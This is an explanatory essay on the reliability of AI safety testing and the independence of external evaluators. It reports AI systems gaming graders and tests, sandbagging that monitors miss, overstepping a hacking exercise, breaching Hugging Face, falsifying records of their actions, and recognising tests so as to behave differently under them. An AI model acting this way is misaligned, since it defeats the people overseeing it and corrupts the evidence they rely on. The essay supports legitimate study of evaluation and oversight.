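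Counting only the cases where a model writes that it is being tested probably misses many others where it is aware of the test. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, reports that the model's activations suggested unexpressed awareness in 6.5% of conversation turns, while the model expressed awareness in only 1.1%. Transformer makes a similar point about Astra, which writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models, so its true rate of test awareness may be higher than the measured rate.

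*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. OpenAI has found that "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it, can increase during training that aims only to make the model more capable, so a developer could make its model harder to test without meaning to.

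### What recognition does to a result

The bank can't tell from a high rate of awareness how wrong a test result is. In the post, cheema objects that Anthropic published the 43% figure without estimating how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic had earlier described the effects in Claude Opus 4.8 as apparently modest.

A small experiment suggests that the effect can differ greatly between two versions of the same product. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment,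 and peralice calls the findings very tentative. But if Calder's model behaved like Fable 5.2, a test that was obviously a test would reveal only about a fifth of its true failure rate.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. In November 2026, researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in Respecting Warnings, an OpenAI safety test, and in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The test checks whether a model stops at a barrier such as an "access denied" message. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

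The models mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. The failures seem to have come from wrong guesses about the test's purpose. Models that correctly inferred that they should respect warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with only 22.8% for those that thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched test and real cases only approximately.

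In the Astra card, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of Respecting Warnings runs and Astra in 19%. Astra may well be better behaved, but part of the difference could be because it is better at guessing what the test is for.

A model can also mistake a real environment for a test. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the exercise and attacked other simulated targets. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. The attacks would be much weaker evidence of danger if Astra attacked only when it correctly judged its environment to be simulated. But AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before overstepping their limits.

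### The argument for expecting strategy

Kovařík and colleagues argue in their paper that testers should plan for more than accidental distortions. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A safety test is useful only if behaviour in the test is evidence of behaviour in use.
2. That stops being true of a system that has aims its developers didn't intend, can plan, and can recognise a test. Passing the test would then be a way to pursue those aims.
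3. Existing systems already show early forms of all three, though mostly in artificial settings.
4. Developers are trying to build systems that plan better and understand more about their situation, and researchers have proposed several ways in which training could produce unintended aims.
5. Tests that ignore this possibility are therefore likely to become uninformative.

The paper appeared in August 2025, and awareness rates from 2026 have since strengthened its third premise. The evidence for unintended aims is still the weakest part. Cheating on a hard task shows that a model will break rules to get a good score, which is very different from having a lasting plan that it hides from testers.

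Models that behave differently under test may only be reacting to surface cues. Test scenarios are often tidier or more dramatic than real requests, and a model may have learned to be careful around such features without having any plan. Some evidence supports this. Manodeep Ray, Vivek Srivastava and colleagues gave ten models, most of them older, a rule that conflicted with a value such as sympathy. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, reports that the models followed the rule more often when a cue suggested that someone might monitor their answers. The average difference ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points across models.

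Kovařík and colleagues reply that it's enough for a system to behave as if it were reasoning strategically. Volkswagen's software had no desires, but it still defeated the emissions test. They also describe an experiment in which researchers tried to stop simulated organisms from replicating quickly by checking their replication rates in certain test episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and quickly everywhere else.

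This reply shows that a test can mislead, but the sceptic's distinction still matters for fixing the test, because if Calder's model reacts to a few stock phrases, the laboratory can remove them, whereas a system that was actively looking for signs of a test might find others.

### What realistic tests could achieve

Kovařík and colleagues return to the coding assistant from their naive safety case to ask what would happen if it were misaligned but couldn't distinguish tests from real work. The company runs 1,000 tests, rejects the assistant if it plants a single security hole, and otherwise uses it 10,000 times. The assistant chooses the probability p of planting a hole in any task. It gains 1 point for each hole it plants in real use and nothing for honest work, so it maximises

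(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × p × 10,000,

which is its chance of passing multiplied by the number of holes it would then plant. The best choice is p = 1/1,001. The assistant passes about 37% of the time, and when it does, it plants about ten holes.

Realistic tests would therefore catch this assistant 63% of the time and, if it passed, keep it honest in 99.9% of tasks. With 10,000 tests, it would still have about a 37% chance of passing, but it would plant only about one hole. If it valued each honest task even a thousandth as much as a planted hole, its best choice would be to plant none.

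These reassuring results hold only if the tests are perfectly realistic. If 1 in 100 real tasks contained something that could never appear in a test, an assistant that misbehaved only in those tasks would plant about 100 holes, and no number of tests would reveal it. The calculation also assumes that the company can recognise a planted hole, but some would look like honest mistakes. Kovařík and colleagues present these models as illustrations and warn against treating their numbers as forecasts.

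Kovařík and colleagues argue against waiting for more evidence that AI systems scheme, as some critics prefer, because successful scheming might leave no evidence and defences take time to develop. These are good reasons to study the problem, but they aren't evidence that any current model is deceiving its testers.

### A game of finding underperforming models

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, tested how well people can detect sandbagging when they don't know which models are doing it. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which they had trained to underperform unless the input contained a password. A referee could use the password to confirm the hidden ability. The red team also gave some models odd but harmless habits to cause false alarms.

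A blue team of similar size had to find the two underperforming models. It could compare the five models with a weaker one it knew to be honest. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary the instructions and examine activations. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could train the models further. The last two columns show how confident the blue team was that each model was sandbagging.

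| Model | What it really was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks only | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look larger | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

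After the first phase, the blue team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The team's confidence was probably exaggerated, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagging model and at most 50% for an honest one.

Reading transcripts failed because the red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model, which made its mistakes look natural. An AI tool for analysing transcripts treated the score of Baobab, an honest model, as a sign of deliberate calibration because it was almost exactly 50%. The blue team also became suspicious of Yew, the honest comparison model with some inactive layers added, because they expected better performance from a model of its apparent size and so found its ordinary mistakes suspicious.

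Changing the instructions worked no better. The team tried 16 additions, including Bible verses, hoping that a large improvement in performance would expose a sandbagging model. But models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved just as much, and different models responded to different additions.

Probes, simple classifiers for detecting signs of deception in a model's activations, correctly singled out Cedar. But they were also triggered by Baobab's double negatives and failed on Oak, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on the Cedar result.

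Further training was the most successful method. Training Cedar on a single correct solution to a task restored its full performance on that task. The blue team ran out of time to try this on Oak, but the researchers later found that it would have raised Oak's score on the hacking tasks by about 35 percentage points. Training on a different task did not reliably expose a model that sandbagged as selectively as Oak, and training against refusals didn't help with either model.

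The method produces false alarms of its own, because training can also teach a model something new. Baobab improved by 10 points on difficult science questions, which kept the blue team suspicious of it. Oak's password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, so most of the 35-point gain from training came from something other than undoing the sandbagging. Training can therefore show what a model can do without showing whether it was hiding anything. That may be enough for the laboratory if it only needs to know whether Calder's model could help someone make a weapon.

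One blue team and two sandbagging models, both made from the same Llama model, are too few to estimate how often these methods work. The red team had also trained the models directly to underperform, as a malicious developer might. Sandbagging that a model reasons about in writing could be easier to detect, or harder if the model adapted to the testers' efforts.

Auditors did better in an earlier game. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams a model trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three teams identified the objective. The fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. This is only weak evidence for giving auditors deeper access, because if one team had failed by chance alone, there was a one-in-four chance it would have been that team. The red team also made no decoy models without a hidden objective, so the game didn't test whether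 auditors would wrongly report one in such a model.

### When cheating spoils the measurement

METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

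METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. Leaving out the cheating runs gave 71 hours, but the interval widened to between 13 and 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks had no data left.

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. But counting it as a success treats finding the answer as equivalent to doing the work. If a developer's safety policy required extra precautions above 100 hours, whether those precautions applied would depend entirely on how these attempts were counted.

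METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It used other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the general trend in AI progress to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. METR also believes that the wording of tasks and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a different laboratory might have found a different rate.

METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported this behaviour. If OpenAI's monitoring could detect cheating and concealment, it would probably also detect something worse. METR adds that it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. That concern is reasonable, but it means that we can learn little from either a clean record or a bad one without separate evidence of how well the monitoring works.

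A clean test record can be misleading. Fable 5.2 appeared to cheat in almost none of peralice's environments, and when an automated grader flagged some runs, peralice first suspected a bug in the grader. Closer inspection showed that the numbers in the model's descriptions of its solutions differed slightly from those in its code, but enough to matter.

### What testers can do

One remedy is to make tests more like real use. OpenAI does this by having a new model write a new final reply to past conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that when the company checked this method on GPT-5.5, the simulated rates of forbidden content typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.2. Tasks in which the model uses tools are harder to simulate convincingly, because another AI system has to invent the tools' responses. When a judge model had to pick the real version from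 pairs of real and simulated Astra tasks, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

In this simulation, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap remained when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, so stated awareness of being tested can't explain it. OpenAI couldn't rule out awareness that the models didn't state.

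The method also can't show what a model would do over a long series of its own decisions, because it replaces only the final turn. Outside laboratories rarely have a developer's conversations to replay. And OpenAI warns, according to Infobae, that each generation of models is better at noticing inconsistencies, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next.

Further training works around sandbagging, and Taylor and colleagues recommend it for now. It needs at least one correct solution to train on, which may be difficult or dangerous to obtain for a task such as making a pathogen. It also can't measure a model's tendencies. Training a model to refuse harmful requests shows only that it can refuse, and changes the behaviour that the laboratory wanted to measure.

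Developers can also try to suppress a model's awareness of being tested by changing its internal activations. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, reducing the activations associated with recognising a test, and then repeated its audits. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions. The ordinary tests may have made the model look safer than it is. But wondering whether a request is a test may also help the model recognise misuse, in which case suppressing this would make it behave worse than it does in real use. The intervention also had little effect on awareness that the model didn't express.

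Monitoring real use avoids the problem of artificial tests, though models can still suspect they are being tested, as the figures from Codex show. Monitoring can only find harm after it has begun, and some misbehaviour looks like an honest mistake. To distinguish them, OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' written reasoning, but it reports that this method has become less reliable with Astra. When researchers instructed Astra to underperform on tests, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI found no sign of Astra doing this uninstructed, but the same monitors might have missed it.

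Redwood Research suggests measuring how well a model can conceal something when told to. A clean audit deserves more trust if the model fails this test and less if it succeeds, as Astra did, whether or not the model is hiding anything.

Comparing the laboratory's result with real use may be the most practical check for the bank. If Calder's model fails on 1 in 200 harmful requests in real use, there is a better than 99% chance that 1,000 such requests from the bank's users would reveal at least one failure, provided someone grades the replies accurately. Over those 1,000 requests, the model would have given dangerous help about five times.

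## Who pays evaluators, what they may see and what they may publish

The bank can grade the replies its users get from Calder's model, but it relies on the laboratory for most other information about the model. Calder chose that laboratory, pays its fee and decides whether to hire it again. Factories in Gujarat, India, had the same arrangement with their pollution auditors, and a randomised trial there provides the best evidence of how it affects results.

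*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the trial, which lasted two years and covered 473 plants. About half of the plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other technicians repeat a random sample of their measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

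Under the old arrangement, auditors' reported emissions clustered just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. Auditors wrongly reported that a plant met the standard in 29% of cases under the old arrangement and about 6% under the new one. Firms that audited plants in both groups reported more truthfully under the new arrangement, so the improvement didn't come just from using more honest auditors. Plants under the new arrangement also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others, mainly because the worst polluters reduced theirs.

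The trial simultaneously changed how auditors were chosen, how they were paid and how closely others checked their work, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Conditions were also more favourable than in AI, because measuring chimney smoke is routine work with a right answer, the regulator could punish a plant for a bad report, and there were enough auditors to assign them at random.

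It is probably easier for an evaluator to be lenient in AI testing than in plant audits. An auditor in Gujarat who wanted to please a plant's owner had to write down a false number. But the laboratory could please Calder by attacking the model for three days instead of ten and truthfully reporting that every attack failed. A second laboratory that repeated the same three days of attacks would get the same result, so a repeat check would have to measure how much effort the first laboratory made as well as whether its report was accurate.

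None of this shows that AI evaluators slant their findings. METR, for example, accepts no payment for its evaluations. But a developer can control much about an investigation without paying for it.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its AI agents could attack software. Hundreds of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to examine how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of their investigation.

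The three researchers had seven agreed questions to answer about events between 26 June and 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's internal investigation and planned fixes. Goyal and colleagues point out that the researchers also couldn't query the main model involved in the breach. OpenAI agreed at the outset that the researchers could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so that version paraphrases some of the others.

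The researchers still found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had been leaving each other messages in a shared store of software packages. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they worked together on ways to fool the automatic scorer. The researchers concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

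Some agents also learned to falsify the records of their actions by making it look as if they had run a different command. The researchers found successful, small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. An evaluator who relies on transcripts may therefore need an independent record of what an agent did.

OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. It invited the researchers back twice, the second time to give them a more complete set of transcripts after they noted gaps in their data. They learned only on that third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was an agent's name. They had little time to analyze over a thousand very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the work to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

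METR took no fee from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. The researchers also knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, which may have influenced them more than the free access did. They acknowledge that this concern affected their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting. They stand by their conclusions and praise OpenAI for answering questions and sharing data openly.

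Paying METR from a central fund, as in Gujarat, wouldn't have removed that pressure, because OpenAI would still have decided whether to invite METR again. An evaluator that depends on the tested party for access has a conflict of interest even if it pays all its own costs.

### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee. Sam Altman of OpenAI responded on 12 September by promising to do the same. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the evaluators Anthropic had in mind could observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models.

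Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for such access. Outsiders have usually tested the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. By then, the company may have been using a dangerous model internally for months, giving it the chance to start a rogue deployment or tamper with its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model, and testing the model can't reveal those. Apollo argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

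Evaluators need more than access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. A public letter signed by more than 200 researchers also calls for independent control over findings and protection from retaliation.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. The two companies had also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, Tom's Guide reports. Evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess.

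That objection is serious, because a damaging report by Faculty's staff could jeopardize both the next evaluation and the sales that colleagues elsewhere in Accenture make with Anthropic. This doesn't mean they will hold back, and a large firm can supply more people than a small nonprofit. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report". But outsiders can't tell whether the partnership influenced a mild conclusion, so Accenture's favorable findings about Anthropic will be less convincing than the same findings from a firm that has no other business with Anthropic.

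Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Anthropic would then pay them no fee, but only organisations that can raise enough from donors could do the work.

### Who controls the report

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

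The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. To prevent this, the negotiators discussed having company staff observe the evaluators as they worked, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Either rule could protect secrets, but employees may speak less openly with a colleague watching, and an evaluator who can work at only one company at a time depends more on that company and can't compare its practices with a rival's.

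Anthropic told Reuters that it was inaccurate to describe all its discussions as attempts to gain significant control. It said that evaluators it had already worked with control their own methods, their conclusions and what they publish. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides get to know each other. OpenAI said it doesn't seek approval over the full text of reports but routinely redacts confidential information. It said evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

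Anthropic's distinction would most restrict the evaluators with the least experience of standing up to the company. If Faculty, its first embedded evaluator, counts as a new firm, Anthropic could insist on approving Faculty's reports. A right of approval is also much broader than a right to redact. A right to redact would let Calder remove a supplier's name from the laboratory's report, while a right of approval would let it block the report until the laboratory changed "the filter fails often" to "the filter has room for improvement".

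Agreements have varied in how much control they give developers over what evaluators publish. METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before it could publish its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary for Claude Opus 5.5, but that METR approved the final text. A contract Reuters saw can prevent evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If the developer also decides what counts as confidential, such a clause can work much like a right of approval.

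Even a fair-minded company would find the boundary hard to draw, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and important evidence of risk. One example was the pace of research at Anthropic, which METR spent 11 weeks studying.

### The four agreements of November

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for a first phase of embedded assessments. *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (ITPro) and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describe what each organisation will do.

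| Organisation | What it will assess | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own monitors may have missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a separate test of monitoring is agreed only in outline |
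| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to help with monitoring and debugging | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will publish some findings |
| Transluce | Gaps and possible improvements in OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Transluce has said its access isn't comparable to an employee's |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers or actions.

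Goodfire's role is closer to a consultant's than an auditor's, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may well help OpenAI find and fix problems, but outsiders should treat its findings about OpenAI as expert advice to the company rather than an independent check.

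### What Apollo agreed to

Apollo's terms are the most detailed that any of the four has published. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the group announced that six of its staff would work within OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims, which OpenAI has divided into two stages:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
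3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo Research defines subversion narrowly, asking whether models ever try to undermine the mechanisms that align or control them or their successors. The group argues that developers must be able to make all four claims with confidence to continue developing frontier AI safely.

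The main terms, as Mowshowitz and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* report them, divide control as follows.

| Subject | What Apollo can do | What OpenAI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Examine relevant code, datasets and reinforcement learning results, and query intermediate versions of models | Limit access to agreed claims, models and periods, and withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
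| Staff | Talk to approved employees and suggest others | Choose who is approved |
| What employees reveal | Publish it if Apollo can establish it independently | Otherwise decide whether to confirm it formally, without which Apollo can't publish it |
| Reports | Publish two reports with its own methods, conclusions and limitations | Ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion |
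| Gaps | State which questions it couldn't assess, and how redactions or refused confirmations affect its conclusions | – |

OpenAI has agreed not to withhold or redact information merely because it is unfavourable. That promise is hard to enforce, since an embarrassing fact about training is often also confidential. Apollo's right to explain the gaps is probably more useful, because it lets Apollo tell readers that it asked for the records of a particular safeguard and OpenAI refused.

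The rule about employees is stricter than it may look. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the team switched off a monitor for a week in October. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the monitoring logs. If it can't see those logs, it needs OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report only the refusal and how that limits its conclusions. But the rule also protects OpenAI from rumours and from employees who are mistaken.

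The third claim may be the hardest of the four to establish, because it requires showing that something has never happened. Suppose OpenAI's models had carried out 10 million internal tasks and Apollo checked 30,000 of them at random without finding any subversion. By the rule of three, Apollo could be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, but the 10 million tasks could still include up to 1,000 attempts. Apollo would have to rely on OpenAI's monitors to search the rest, so the third claim depends on the fourth.

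### Objections and replies

Critics said these terms were much narrower than the employee-like access Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. She also objected that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees help outsiders find things the outsiders have overlooked.

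Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, replied that the company was giving evaluators deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI added that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

Both sides have a point. Few employees can read every project's files, and a company has good reason not to open thousands of private conversations to outsiders. But an employee who suspects a problem can ask a colleague about it informally, while an evaluator from Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with someone who isn't approved. A person with something unwelcome to report may not want the company to know they spoke to an evaluator.

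OpenAI's commitment was already in doubt because the company had dismissed three safety employees, who later said they worried it was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI presents the same terms as an early stage that it will build on. The timing of the dismissals doesn't show why they happened, so they don't settle which account is right. Korbak's criticism of the access is easier to assess, since anyone can compare Apollo's published terms with what Altman promised.

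Mowshowitz reads the terms as Korbak does but is more positive about the programme. He thinks OpenAI chose credible partners for useful work that it did not have to allow. He does note, though, that OpenAI's announcement cited the White House accord and left out Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

The disagreement sharpened in early December, when Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI was treating one part of one model's training as the whole scope of the evaluation. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that outside experts told TechCrunch this would stop Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems follow their developers' aims. Nightingale predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

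OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. He said that evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. OpenAI didn't specify which part of Meinke's statement was wrong, and neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused.

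The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI has supplied a lot of material about a single run. That material could be enough to test whether the run rewarded subversion, but it would reveal little about how other models behaved in internal use, which is the subject of the third claim. METR's assessment appears to cover the same run, so the two groups could at least compare their findings on it.

The public learned of this dispute within three weeks of the announcement, while the evaluation was still under way. If the contract had kept its own terms secret, Apollo might have had to wait until its final report to mention the problem, or leave it out. Speaking up is still risky for Apollo because OpenAI decides whether there will be a second pilot.

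### Ways to pay and choose evaluators

Apollo Research says it bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from taking part in evaluating it. Such rules deal with an individual who owns shares in the developer, but they don't help when the whole organisation needs the developer's money or goodwill. Whether it does depends on how the overall arrangement between them works.

| Arrangement | Example | What might make the evaluator lenient or less thorough |
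|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses and pays | Faculty at Anthropic | It could lose the next contract, or other business with the developer |
| The developer chooses, and the evaluator funds itself | METR at OpenAI | It could lose future access, and its donors may not pay for enough staff |
| The customer chooses and pays | A laboratory working for Calder's bank | The customer may not care about harm to strangers |
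| A government runs the evaluator | AISI | It may depend on developers' cooperation, and ministers may not want to upset them |
| An independent body assigns the evaluator and pays from a central fund | The Gujarat trial | It has little reason to please the developer, but may want to please the body that runs the fund |

A simple calculation shows why repeat checks alone are an expensive way to keep a paid evaluator honest. Suppose the laboratory expects to earn $500,000 in future profit from Calder, but only if Calder's model passes. A second laboratory repeats one test in five and always detects a false pass. A false pass then gives the first laboratory an 80% chance of keeping the $500,000 and a 20% chance of exposure. Lying pays unless exposure costs it more than

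(0.8 × $500,000) / 0.2 = $2 million.

If the second laboratory detects only half of the false passes it checks, the chance of exposure falls to 10%, and exposure must cost the first laboratory $4.5 million to deter it from issuing a false pass. A small laboratory may not have that much to lose. But if someone other than Calder chooses the next evaluator and sets the fee, the laboratory gains nothing from a false pass, and even a modest loss of reputation is enough to deter it.

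The calculation leaves out evaluators' principles, which may be why many of them work in safety. It also assumes that an evaluator knows it is lying, but a friendly relationship may only lead the evaluator to accept an explanation it should have questioned.

Random assignment is harder in AI than it was in Gujarat. If only three organisations can properly test whether a model helps with biological weapons, drawing among them does little to keep evaluators and developers from becoming familiar with each other, and one of the three may already work for a rival developer. The body running the scheme would have to check evaluators' qualifications first and could then draw from a separate list for each kind of claim. Developers could pay into the fund according to their size, so that a critical report wouldn't change what any of them owed.

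Goyal and colleagues also point out a choice between giving deep access to a few embedded evaluators and giving limited access to many evaluators who are more independent. A developer may trust only a handful of people with its training records, and those people then have the most to lose if it stops inviting them. A university group with an ordinary account can write whatever it likes about the public model, but would never have seen the agents' message board. If both kinds of evaluator were used, the embedded team could search the company's records for the cause of what a critical outsider had found.

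The bank could borrow much of the Gujarat design without waiting for a regulator. Its contract could list five acceptable laboratories and let the bank draw one at random. Calder would pay the fee in advance into an account that neither Calder nor the laboratory controls, and the laboratory would receive the money whatever its findings. A second laboratory would repeat a randomly chosen part of the work on the same version of the model. Calder could remove trade secrets from the report, but the laboratory would have the right to tell the bank what Calder had refused to show it and which conclusions it couldn't reach as a result. Calder would probably accept these terms if the bank were a large enough customer, and would otherwise look for a customer that asked for less.

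## Laws, penalties and informants that make false claims costly

Even if the bank chooses the laboratory at random, Calder could lie about things the laboratory can't check, such as how many tests Calder's own staff ran. Whether Calder benefits from the lie depends on how likely someone is to expose it and how much Calder would then lose.

### When a false claim pays

The economist Gary Becker set out the reasoning in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Someone who cares only about money will break a rule when

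gain > chance of detection × penalty.

If a false safety claim has a 10% chance of detection, a $1 million fine costs the company $100,000 on average, so it deters only lies worth less than that. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, a fine of 3% of turnover would be $300 million, which at the same chance of detection would deter lies worth up to $30 million. That is more than many single contracts are worth, but a developer could gain far more by releasing a leading model a few months before its rivals.

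This calculation assumes that a company keeps its gain even if it is caught. If a court also takes the gain away, the limits rise only to about $111,000 and $33 million, because the company still keeps the money nine times out of ten. Raising the chance of detection to 50% helps much more, since the $1 million fine alone would then deter lies worth up to $500,000.

Many people wouldn't lie no matter how much they stood to gain, and a company also loses customers when someone exposes its false claim. But regulators often impose less than the maximum fine, and the executive who approved the claim may have left by the time the company pays.

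### What the laws require

| Law or agreement | What developers must disclose | Who checks | Maximum penalty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documents on request; serious incidents | The European Commission, which can test the model itself | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, a report with each new model, risks from internal use, critical incidents | The Attorney General, who can sue | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
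| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster incident reports | A new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | From January 2027 |
| White House accord | What each company promised | An outside auditor or evaluator | None | Since September 2026 |

The EU's rules give a regulator the most power to find out whether a claim is true. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer that, deliberately or through negligence, refuses access or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

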